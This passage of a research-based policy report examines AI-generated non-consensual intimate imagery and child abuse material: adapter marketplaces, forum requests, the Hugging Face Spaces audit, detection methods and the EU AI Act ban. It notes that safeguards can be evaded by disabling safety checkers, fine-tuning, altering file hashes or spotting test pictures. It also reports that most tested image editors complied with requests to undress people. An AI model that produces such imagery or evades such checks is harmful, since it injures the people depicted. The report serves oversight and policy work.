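Wagner and Cetinic also analysed the ratings of 40.6 million images that users had posted on Civitai. The share rated above PG, the mildest level, rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024. These images were not necessarily all explicit, because the next level, PG-13, covers revealing clothes and some violence. Civitai assigns ratings partly by software, and such classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men. The sample also includes only images that users chose to post. Because the site's rules prohibited explicit pictures of real people, the increase is weak evidence about NCII.

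The adapter files contain more direct evidence, because many include their training pictures' captions, which are usually written by software. Among the popular files whose captions Wagner and Cetinic could read, about half included at least one tag from a sexual category, and 5.6 per cent included terms that usually refer to sexualised children. A file's title and sample pictures may not show any of this.

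Civitai also let users pay for custom work by posting a "bounty", a request with a reward in the site's virtual currency. Other users competed to fulfil it. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62 per cent were for a LoRA file rather than a finished picture, so one payment could produce a tool that many people would reuse.

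Adult requests made up 48 per cent of the total and became the majority of weekly requests by September 2024. Payments were small, averaging \$6.00 for an adult request and \$5.30 for any other, though some requesters also discussed paying people outside the bounty system.

Real people were the subject of 323 requests, 289 for women and 31 for men. Only 24 of the 323 were counted as adult requests, which is probably too low. Ghosh and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 to find requests for real people, but it refused to process the most explicit example images, so they gave it only the title and description of requests that Civitai had rated as adult. The search would have missed any of these that identified their target only through a photograph. A LoRA requested with modest example pictures can also produce explicit ones.

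The most active fifth of users who posted requests targeting real people made 56 per cent of those requests. In four cases the requester claimed that the target was themselves or their spouse, but nobody could verify this. Civitai displayed a notice on many requests targeting real people, which told users to keep the pictures non-sexual and explained how the person depicted could ask for removal. The notice was missing from 10 of the 24 adult requests.

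### Private individuals

Adapters on public sites mostly depict famous people, perhaps because few strangers would download an adapter of a private individual. The targets are different where users can request an adapter of anyone.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied part of the anonymous forum 4chan where people post photographs and ask others to turn them into sexual images. In 41 days from late January to early March 2026, they identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos. About 56 per cent of these, and 60 per cent of the videos alone, showed people who were not celebrities. Of the 16,876 requests they found, 75 per cent targeted non-celebrities. The study's broad definition of a celebrity included anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform.

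Software was used to classify people as celebrities or non-celebrities, and it was right for 88 of 100 test images. If most of its mistakes were celebrities labelled as non-celebrities, the true share of non-celebrities among the images and videos could be below half. The share among requests is further above half, so such mistakes are less likely to bring it below half.

Cui and colleagues describe a large shift towards non-celebrity targets, who made up 4.7 per cent in earlier research. But that research focused on a website that allowed only celebrities as targets. Some of the increase may be real, since the tools have become much easier to use, but these two figures can't show how much.

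They also used detection software to estimate which models people had used. It attributed 36 per cent of the fully generated celebrity images to SDXL, but only 18 per cent of the non-celebrity ones. The researchers think this is because SDXL has many ready-made LoRAs for celebrities. For a private person, users can instead give a single photograph to an image editor or a video model. Such software can misidentify a model, and the researchers left out 2,363 photographs in which AI had only removed or replaced clothing, because the software could not reliably attribute them. Still, the pattern supports the concern that counting adapters misses many private victims.

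Adapters for celebrities were still circulating. The forum's posts and guides linked to 4,216 downloadable models, including 864 LoRAs for making sexual images of particular people. Nearly all of these LoRAs depicted women, and they covered 492 celebrities.

### How newcomers get the tools

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied how people learn to make these images. They analysed 282,154 comments from another part of 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, all from June to November 2025. They used only the text and never viewed the images.

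Guides that 4chan users linked in each new discussion led to 156 LoRA files of 141 female celebrities and none of men. This count covers only one collection of guides and doesn't estimate how many such files exist. LoRAs of any kind came up in 13,834 of the 4chan comments.

In this dataset, 6,098 comments were requests for celebrities and only 190 were for private individuals, almost the reverse of what Cui and colleagues found. The two communities differ, since one exists largely to exchange tools and the other to take requests. The methods matter too, because software that processes only text may not classify the target as a private person when a request consists of a stranger's photograph and a few words.

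The studies also differ on how often requesters got what they wanted. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for images, or 0.4 per cent, received one in reply. Cui and colleagues searched the whole discussion for an image of the same person and found one for 23 per cent. By either measure most requests went unmet, which gives people a reason to learn to make the images themselves.

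Medeiros and colleagues define "educators" as users who share guides and files, replace dead links and help others with technical problems. Educators wrote only 1.3 per cent of comments. Of the 172 named users who posted generated content, 71 had started in another role, mostly by joining discussions. Forty of those 71 had interacted with an educator before they first posted content.

This suggests that educators matter, but it doesn't prove that they turn people into creators. Named users wrote less than 5 per cent of the comments, and the paper gives no comparable figure for people who talked to educators but never posted an image. The researchers suggest that the share may be higher than 40 out of 71, because some users had started creating before the study began. That would mean the study undercounted new creators, but not necessarily that it underestimated the share who had help.

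Cui and colleagues also identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five images or videos. Together these users posted 21 per cent of everything the study found, and 17 of them gave others technical advice.

People who did not want to learn to make the images themselves had more options in the Reddit communities. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments there that mentioned commercial nudifier apps, and two-thirds included a referral link. Some apps gave users free credits for bringing in customers. On 4chan, by contrast, 30 per cent of reactions to such products were negative, while 90 per cent of reactions to shared LoRAs were positive.

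Nudifier apps require so little skill that school students use them on classmates. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports of this from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023.

### Why people make sexual images with AI

Many people who make sexual images with AI do not depict real people without consent. For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 creators of AI-generated sexual content, including hobbyists, sex workers, tool builders and community moderators. Many had a background in computing, and others came from the arts or the sex industry.

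They gave several motives. Some wanted to explore niche sexual interests or express themselves creatively. Others wanted to earn money, learn technical skills, or belong to a community where they could discuss their interests openly. Some objected to what they saw as sexual censorship. A few started after a safety filter on an ordinary AI tool made them curious, which filter developers may not expect.

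Three of the 28 said they had also made NCII, and a fourth said a friend had. Their targets included celebrities, strangers and people they knew. The reasons they gave were sexual gratification, boredom, status in a community and payment. Some argued that the images did no harm, and others described making them as a kind of security work.

We can't estimate how common NCII is among such creators from three out of 28, because Mink and colleagues recruited from communities that prohibit it and participants had good reason not to mention it. The interviews show that the two groups overlap and share some methods, including fine-tuning. A general-purpose adapter for sexual images may serve both someone who depicts fictional adults and someone who targets a real person.

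### Which video models people use

This overlap complicates the evidence on video. Kamachee and colleagues could not directly measure which open-weight models people used for NCII, so they counted search results for sexual content in general and assumed that a model popular for this would also be popular for NCII.

For each of ten model families, they compared its share of sexual results with its share of other results:

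$$R = \frac{p_{\text{sexual}}}{p_{\text{other}}}$$

The table gives $R$ for the four families that Kamachee and colleagues call disproportionately sexual in use. A value above 1 means that a family is more prominent in sexual content than elsewhere. On Reddit, for example, Wan 2.x had 40.1 per cent of the results in sexual communities and 15.8 per cent in the others, so $R$ is 40.1/15.8, or about 2.5. The middle column combines Civitai with a site that archives Civitai's models.

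| Family | Reddit results | Model listings | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | not available |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Only Wan is above 1 on every available measure. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video are each above 1 on only one measure, so the evidence against them is much weaker. LTX-Video's 2.33 is the ratio of two small shares, 5.9 per cent of sexual listings and 2.5 per cent of the others.

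The ratio also does not show Wan's dominance on Civitai. Wan accounts for 90.6 per cent of the non-sexual videos there, so $R$ could not exceed $100/90.6 \approx 1.10$ even if Wan had made every sexual video.

Search results are a crude measure of use, since a Reddit post complaining about a model counts the same as one praising it. The assumption about NCII is a bigger problem, because people who target a real person could prefer different models from people who invent a character. Targeting a real person requires a model that preserves a face from a photograph, which matters less for an invented character.

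The 4chan data concern sexual videos of real people, so they offer a partial check. Cui and colleagues' detection software attributed 66.5 per cent of these videos to Wan and 7.3 per cent to HunyuanVideo. This supports the conclusion about Wan, but the data come from one forum and the attributions rely on software.

The results can also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found that Grok Imagine, which runs on xAI's servers, was less prominent in sexual Reddit communities than elsewhere, with a ratio of 0.58. In late December, people began using Grok's image editor to make NCII on a large scale, and it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

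### Official figures on child abuse material

For CSAM, the main figures come from organisations that receive reports or search for the material. The Internet Watch Foundation says it identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026).

That modest increase combines a sharp rise in videos with a fall in still images. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, and YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) confirms that the 2025 total of 8,029 includes them. The other 4,586 were still images. The 2024 total must have been about 7,000, nearly all of it still images, so their number fell by about a third. It then rose again, and in October 2026 the foundation said it had found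 more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025.

These figures cover only material that analysts found and judged to be realistic abuse, so they can change when analysts search in new places. They don't give the number of children harmed or identify the generators and add-ons involved. They also can't show what share of all CSAM is AI-generated. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 confirmed reports, but a report may be a web address, an image or something else, so that total and these figures use different units.

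A different count comes from Report Remove, a service the charity runs with the helpline Childline for children who want sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports in which children believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The figure depends on children recognising a fake and knowing where to report it, and some of the images may have been faked without AI.

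Medeiros and colleagues note that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate CSAM from uploaded images or text prompts. The 67,000 reports in 2024 covered a broader category, so the lower 2025 figure does not represent a fall. The 2025 figure counts reported attempts, not finished images, and probably misses most use of open-weight models at home, where usually nobody else sees the uploads or prompts.

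## What hosting sites have done about harmful adapters

People can use an adapter at home without anyone seeing, but they usually download it from a hosting site, which can inspect the file before sharing it. The hosting site Civitai banned all adapters of real people in May 2025, mainly because payment companies insisted. Users then re-uploaded thousands of the banned files to Hugging Face, another hosting site, which has no such ban and has removed files mostly after journalists pointed them out.

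### What a host can check

The information an uploader supplies, such as the file's name, description, tags and sample pictures, is the easiest to check but also the easiest to falsify. Some LoRA files also contain a record of their training, but its level of detail depends on the software that made the file.

For *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute collected the descriptions and training records of 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hosting site. One popular training program, which made 21 per cent of the files, records the settings, details of the training pictures and how often each caption appeared. Another, which made 45 per cent, records little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Uploaders control these records too, so a host can't rely on them.

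A host can also compute a file's hash to recognise copies of files it has already removed. The common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Identical copies always have the same hash, whatever their names, and different files practically never do. However, a host cannot tell from the hash what a new file is for.

Another option is to load the adapter and look at what it generates, but this is slow and works only if the tester guesses the right prompts. It can't be used for CSAM, because even attempting to generate such material is illegal in the United States and elsewhere (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation without Generation*). The remaining option is to examine the adapter's weights.

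### Reading an adapter's purpose from its weights

The numbers in a LoRA file have no labels, and different numbers can do the same thing. Suppose a file for a watercolour style changes a single layer, with this update:

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

A second file could hold 6 and 8 in $B$ and 0.5 and 1 in $A$. None of its numbers match those in the first file, but the product is identical. Real files hold millions of numbers, which also vary with the rank, the training settings and the base model.

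Africa and colleagues get around this by extracting the direction in which each update changes the layer's output most strongly, which they call $u_1$. For both watercolour files, $u_1$ is (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4) scaled to length 1. Doubling the strength of the LoRA changes every number in the update but not this direction. Their program joins the directions from many cross-attention layers into one long list and gives it to a simple classifier. The program doesn't need to load the base model or generate an image.

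The classifier still has to learn from examples which directions go with which subjects. The researchers could not use CSAM adapters, so they trained 957 harmless ones, 300 on faces of children, youths or adults and the rest on subjects such as birds, textures and scenes. They scored the classifier by the chance that it ranks a random adapter of the right kind above a random adapter of another kind, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.993 on the three age groups and 0.976 across all seven kinds of subject. When the researchers hid an adapter's subject behind a secret trigger word, the weights still partly revealed it.

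These scores are high, but the researchers made all the files themselves, with one subject in each. They also had to train a separate detector for each base model. Many adapters that depict children are harmless, such as one for a picture book, so a host would also need to test for sexual content before removing anything.

Suriyakumar and colleagues, some of whom work at the child-safety organisation Thorn, tested a different method on real CSAM adapters, which they accessed through authorised bodies. Their program runs the base model with the adapter on random noise, without a prompt. It records the denoiser's internal activity and never decodes a picture. They report that this reliably detects adapters trained on adult pornography or CSAM. Unlike Africa and colleagues' method, it needs a graphics processor, though the two did about equally well on the 957 harmless files.

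Even an accurate screening tool can produce mostly false alarms if harmful files are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 uploads are harmful, and the tool catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 95 harmful files and 999 harmless ones, and somebody would have to tell them apart without generating any images.

Both methods estimate what an adapter was trained on, not what people can do with it. A detector will find no trace of nudity in a LoRA trained on ordinary portraits, even if someone later loads it into a base model that generates nudity. A host that wants to prevent this use has to decide whether to allow adapters of real people at all.

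### Civitai's rules before 2025

Civitai originally allowed adapters of real people but banned sexual images of them. The rule covered what users posted on the site and did not affect what they made on their own computers.

In late 2023 the site introduced bounties, rewards that users offer for custom models. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many of the first requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and at least one was for a private person with no significant public presence online.

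Outside companies forced changes. OctoML, which supplied the computing for Civitai's own image generator, began blocking explicit images after an investigation by 404 Media. Civitai told its users that it was looking for another provider, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. In April 2024, Civitai announced Vault, a private storage feature that a revised version of *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes as seemingly designed to resist moderation.

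### Payment companies and the ban

Payment companies had more leverage over Civitai than OctoML did, because Civitai could not easily replace them. Under pressure from these companies, Civitai banned several categories of extreme content in April 2025. It also made content that showed real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money with it, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

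Civitai lost its card processor despite these changes. From 23 May, users could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by credit card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

Civitai banned depictions of real people the same week. Its *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, famous or not, however mild the content. This included fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. The announcement mentions new laws in the United States and Europe, which may have mattered, but the payment talks set the deadline. It states that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and that Civitai had to finish it that week.

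Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data that Wagner and Cetinic gave to 404 Media. The two earlier counts, based on tags and flags, had each found about 34,000. The newer figure is probably higher because the site had grown since then and some uploaders had not labelled their files.

*From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) describes Civitai's moderation as of November. The site scans prompts, model descriptions, comments and usernames, and classifies both uploaded and generated images. It tries to detect celebrities and other real people, works with Thorn to find CSAM, and collects millions of image ratings a month from its users. Earlier that year, Civitai also used "semi-permeable membranes", LoRA files that stop a model from combining certain kinds of content. These appear to be the erasers that Lyu and colleagues invented. Users can't leave them out when the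 model runs on Civitai's own servers.

The post gives no error rates for any of this, and its list doesn't include reading adapters' weights. Civitai regained card payments through a separate service, Civitai Green, which the payment company Stripe supports. The ban may not be permanent. In May, Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which could allow some adapters of real people to return.

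### The move to Hugging Face

Civitai briefly let uploaders retrieve their files before deleting them. Hundreds of users joined an effort to save the models, and some shared software for copying them to Hugging Face in batches. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face.

Many of the copies on Hugging Face had names such as "Test model", and their pages did not name the people depicted, so a search for a celebrity's name would not have found them. Wagner and Cetinic had recorded the name, old address and SHA-256 hash of each model that Civitai deleted. The people saving the models ran a separate index that linked the same details to the new copies, and a reporter used both to identify the files. The generic names therefore hid the files from moderators and casual visitors, but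 not from people who knew about the index.

Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media. Its content policy bans sexual content "created without explicit consent" but does not ban models just for depicting real people. Some models of real people have other plausible uses. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, but the vast majority depicted female celebrities.

A week later, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, described dozens of models on Hugging Face whose file names stated a pornographic purpose. Hugging Face could have found these with a text search. A spokesperson said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report any they knew of. After Transformer sent a list of links, Hugging Face removed only some of the models and did not ban the main uploaders.

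Little had changed by June 2026. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was hosting more than a dozen LoRAs for making nude pictures of political figures, including members of Congress. None had an age check. Some of the previous year's files were gone, but most of the accounts that uploaded them remained. Hugging Face also enforces its rules unevenly for other kinds of model. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the company removed a language model advertised for cyberattacks but left up other unrestricted models from the same uploader. Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, so its moderation is now a question for a much larger company.

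### The audit of Hugging Face Spaces

Hugging Face also runs models through "Spaces", small web apps that users build and the site hosts, often for free. Visitors can use them to try a model without installing anything. The site has about 1.5 million Spaces. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study by the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined them in three ways.

They first looked for safeguards in the code. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Three per cent of these checked their output, mostly with Stable Diffusion's old safety checker, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted. The language model may have misread some code, and a code review would miss a filter that runs elsewhere, such as on another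 company's server that the Space calls.

A missing filter matters less if the model itself won't produce the material. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore tested the models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces, giving each the same AI-generated picture of a person and one plain instruction, with no tricks, to undress the person. Seven of the nine models complied. Because the test used only one picture and one instruction, it can't show how reliably a model complies, or whether the other two would have resisted a second attempt.

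To find out what visitors ask for, they then set up their own image-editing Spaces and logged the requests for a week. The Spaces generated nothing and always returned an error message. The logs contained 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, which a second AI model classified. The percentages are theirs, and the approximate numbers are calculated from them.

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
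|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Seeking to undress or sexualise a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women made up 95 per cent of the people users wanted to undress or sexualise. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6 per cent of requests. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern in requests on 4chan.

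Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. It could also be too high. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that mainstream tools such as Gemini and ChatGPT refuse sexual requests. People who want to make such requests therefore have a particular reason to try a Space. Some may also have reworded a request and tried again after an error message. The researchers could not tell how many people were involved, because they deliberately recorded no accounts or addresses. They also could not tell how many of the submitted pictures showed real people. They checked a sample of the classifications by hand but published no error rate. Still, sexual use would be rare only if the true share were many times smaller than 73 per cent.

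The design also kept the harm low. Visitors to the Spaces were told not to submit personal information, and AI Forensics gave Hugging Face the findings before publishing them.

### Hugging Face's answer and the referrals

Hugging Face's response is known mainly through the magazine WIRED, which covered the audit. Senator Maggie Hassan repeated the response's two main points in a letter to the company, which the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published on 30 July. Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on this. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asked the company to say by 20 August which technical limits prevented this, whether it had ever tried, and how many Spaces it had removed.

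*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service that takes reports of illegal online content.

AI Forensics replied to the technical objection in August with a working prototype. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a program that submits a test picture to a Space, then uses one tool to compare the face in the result with the original and another to look for sexual content. If the result is sexual and still shows the same face, the Space can probably make NCII. An explicit result with a different face doesn't depict the person in the original photograph.

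A program can do this only if it can operate the Space automatically. Bouchaud and Faddoul report that 83 per cent of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a common toolkit that lets other programs send requests. Their prototype found several Spaces that could undress people in images.

Hugging Face and AI Forensics could both be right, because they are talking about different tasks. A single filter for every request on every Space would be hard to build, because Spaces run whatever code their builders write. Testing the popular image editors every week would be much easier, and the company would learn which builders to contact or which Spaces to suspend.

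### How accurate the available tools are

Hash matching almost never flags the wrong file, but it finds only exact copies. It would have worked well against the files from Civitai, because their hashes were already on Wagner and Cetinic's list. If Hugging Face had checked new uploads against such a list, it could have found the generically named copies without opening them. Uploaders could evade this check by altering their files, since any change produces a new hash. The $u_1$ direction survives some alterations, including rescaling and lower numerical precision, so it might help a host recognise an altered copy, but Africa and colleagues tested it for identifying subjects, not for this purpose.

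Hugging Face has published two small classifiers that builders can add to a Space to screen prompts. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes the first as a minimal safeguard that needs very little computing power. On test prompts it scored about 0.92 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of requests for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. According to the page, some prompts from public tests were also in the training data, so the score may be too high.

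Hugging Face's *ncii-guard-v02* reports on the second version in more detail. The classifier gives each prompt a score from 0 to 1, and the builder chooses the cut-off above which a prompt counts as an NCII request. The table shows two cut-offs. "Disguised" requests are ones the developers altered, mostly with unusual spelling or characters.

| Cut-off | Flags that were correct | Plain requests caught | Disguised requests caught |
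|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.0% | 85.7% | 70.2% |
| 0.935 | 95.1% | 82.9% | 63.8% |

The test had only 70 plain NCII requests, so a difference of a few points means little. The share of flags that are correct also depends on the share of requests that are harmful, which was 7 per cent in the test. In AI Forensics' Spaces, about 61 per cent of requests sought to undress or sexualise someone. If the filter performed as well there at the lower cut-off, out of 1,000 requests it would catch about 520 harmful ones, miss about 90 and wrongly flag about 4.

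It would probably do worse in practice, because it works only in English and AI Forensics' visitors wrote in 33 languages. It also doesn't analyze the picture, so it can't detect whether the person is a child. Hugging Face recommends using it as one signal for human review, not as an automatic block. For a free web app with no moderators, however, the realistic choice may be between an imperfect automatic block and no block at all.

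Bouchaud and Faddoul propose a test that does examine pictures, but they give no error rate for it. They acknowledge that its result depends on an arbitrary threshold for how similar two faces must be, and that a nudity detector misses requests to sexualise someone who stays clothed. The test also needs a face in the input picture, so it would miss a Space that makes NCII of celebrities from their names alone. A builder who knew about the test could try to make a Space recognise the test pictures and refuse only those.

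Gated access makes people log in and accept conditions before they download a model. This discourages some casual users and leaves a record of who downloaded it. But the uploader normally decides whether to use a gate, and someone who shares adapters for making non-consensual intimate images has little reason to. No one seems to have measured how much misuse gates prevent.

Moderation by default could reach more people. The few Spaces that checked their output mostly used a ready-made checker, which suggests that builders will use a safeguard if it comes with the tools. Hugging Face owns Gradio, so it could include prompt and image filters in the standard template for image editors and require builders to give a reason for removing them. Builders with bad intentions would still remove them. The audit can't show how many of the unfiltered Spaces came from such builders and how many came from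 builders who never thought about filtering, but the second group's behavior would be easy to change.

### Removal and displacement

The usual objection to removing adapters is that they reappear elsewhere, as thousands of Civitai's did. Two months after the ban, 404 Media had found about a tenth of the deleted adapters on Hugging Face. The share still available is probably higher, because people were still uploading files and may have used other sites too. The reposted adapters may also include the most popular ones.

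But a surviving copy is less useful than the original listing. On Civitai, anyone could search for a name, look at sample pictures and download the file, or pay someone to make an adapter that didn't exist yet. A file called "Test model" is useful only to people who know where to find the index that lists it. Other hosts were also becoming stricter. Tensor.Art, a similar site, announced temporary limits on pornographic and celebrity models, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that uploaders were running out of easy places to host their models.

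The ban may do more to limit new adapters than old ones. Most LoRAs fit only one family of base models, so saved files become less useful when users switch to a newer generator. Someone then has to train replacements, which the largest site no longer accepts or rewards. This should reduce the supply over time, though Cui and colleagues still found such files circulating in early 2026. Nobody seems to have measured whether people made less NCII after the ban.

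Removing adapters was never likely to help private individuals much, because an image editor needs only one photograph of its target. Almost none of the requests to AI Forensics' Spaces involved a recognisable public figure. Hugging Face has much more control over Spaces than over downloads, because the editors run on machines it provides. If it suspended the Spaces that fail an automated test, some users would install a model at home or pay for a nudifier app, but both take more effort or money than typing a sentence into a free web page.

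## What the law requires of developers, adapter makers, hosts and users

In July 2026, Hugging Face could treat an image editor that undressed people as a breach of its own content policy. Since 2 December, European Union law has banned AI systems that make NCII or CSAM. The ban is easy to apply to a web app that anyone can use, but much harder to apply to a LoRA file, which does nothing until somebody loads it into a generator, or to the person who loads it at home.

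### The EU ban

The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it to Article 5(1), the list of forbidden practices, as points (ba) and (bb). The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had not included it in its draft. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the member states' governments introduced it in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed an equivalent ban on NCII at the same time.

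Point (ba) concerns realistic images, videos and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The consent must be for "that generation or manipulation", so an actor who agrees to an adapter of her face has not agreed to the sexual pictures that strangers make with it.

Point (bb) covers CSAM, regardless of consent. It makes an exception where national law offers a "without right" defence, for example to police investigating a crime. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before a regulation's articles), this exception can include testing whether a system complies with the ban. It could therefore allow more direct tests than the ones researchers have mostly done with harmless stand-ins, but only in countries whose law provides the defence.

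In April, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) supported the ban on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, but called for careful drafting so that it would not apply to legitimate uses. The final definition of NCII is fairly narrow. It excludes cartoons, invented adults and the brightening of an existing nude picture. It also excludes a realistic fake of a colleague in a bikini, provided the picture shows no intimate parts or explicit activity.

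The AI Act treats providers, who develop a system and offer it to others, differently from deployers, who use one. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system that either:

- has the forbidden material as its intended purpose, or
- makes the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and lacks adequate safeguards.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

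Suppose a company sells a program for retouching holiday photos. If customers could repeatedly use ordinary instructions to make it undress people, a company without safeguards breaks the ban, even though that isn't the program's purpose. A customer who only uses the program to remove strangers from beach pictures doesn't break the ban.

Deployers are also not responsible for accidents. This protects a company whose harmless fine-tuning brings back nudity the developer had erased, as happened in several of the experiments on concept revival. But if the company sells access to the fine-tuned model, it becomes a provider, and it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result, because those experiments are public.

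### What makes a safeguard adequate

The safeguards listed as examples in the European Union's recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and letting people report it. Preventive measures should be reasonable for the system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

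Only two of these measures, data cleaning and refusal training, change the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the rest. Fine-tuning can undo much of the effect of those two. A developer could therefore use the best methods available and still fail to reduce the likelihood enough.

The recitals make some allowance for this. When people get around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the regulation mentions open-source releases as an example. A developer that can't recall copies from people's computers presumably doesn't have to, though it might have to improve the next version. But this allowance covers corrections after release and does not clearly permit weaker safeguards at the start.

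A developer's obligations also depend on whether loading a LoRA counts as a "significant technical modification". A LoRA changes the model's weights, which suggests that it does, but in many programs loading one takes only a few clicks. If it counts, the developer can ignore what its model does with a LoRA attached. Otherwise, the developer has to consider the add-ons people are likely to use, and a safeguard that fails as soon as someone loads a popular one may not be adequate.

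The regulation doesn't define the phrase. Under one sensible reading, training an adapter on a new subject is a substantial change, but choosing a finished one from a menu is not. The builder of an app with such a menu would find it especially hard to call the choice a modification, because Article 5 lists "user-facing functionalities" among the things that can make an outcome foreseeable. Switching off Stable Diffusion's safety checker is also hard to describe as significant.

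On 2 December, the Commission published draft guidelines on the ban, and people can comment on them until 8 January 2027. The final version will influence enforcers, but it won't settle the law. The Commission's announcement of its earlier Article 5 guidelines, *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, describes those guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

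### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A nudifier start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which may not deter a business that expects to be short-lived.

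The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as systems within very large platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise most others. If Black Forest Labs offers an image editor built on its own FLUX model, the AI Office would normally be responsible, provided FLUX counts as general-purpose. If an unrelated start-up builds a nudifier on the same model, a national authority would handle the case. When national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, the Office has four months to tell them whether it will.

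According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudifier apps from spreading. It did not announce a similar request to any site that hosts models or adapters.

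Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the biggest nudifiers were still online the day the ban took effect. Most of the biggest sites remained accessible in at least two EU countries. The first day is too early to judge enforcement, but the operators had known about the ban since July.

A grace period also ended on the same date for providers of image generators that were on the EU market before August. They now have to mark the generators' output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. If a separate program adds the mark after the model has made the picture, a home user can remove that step as easily as the safety checker.

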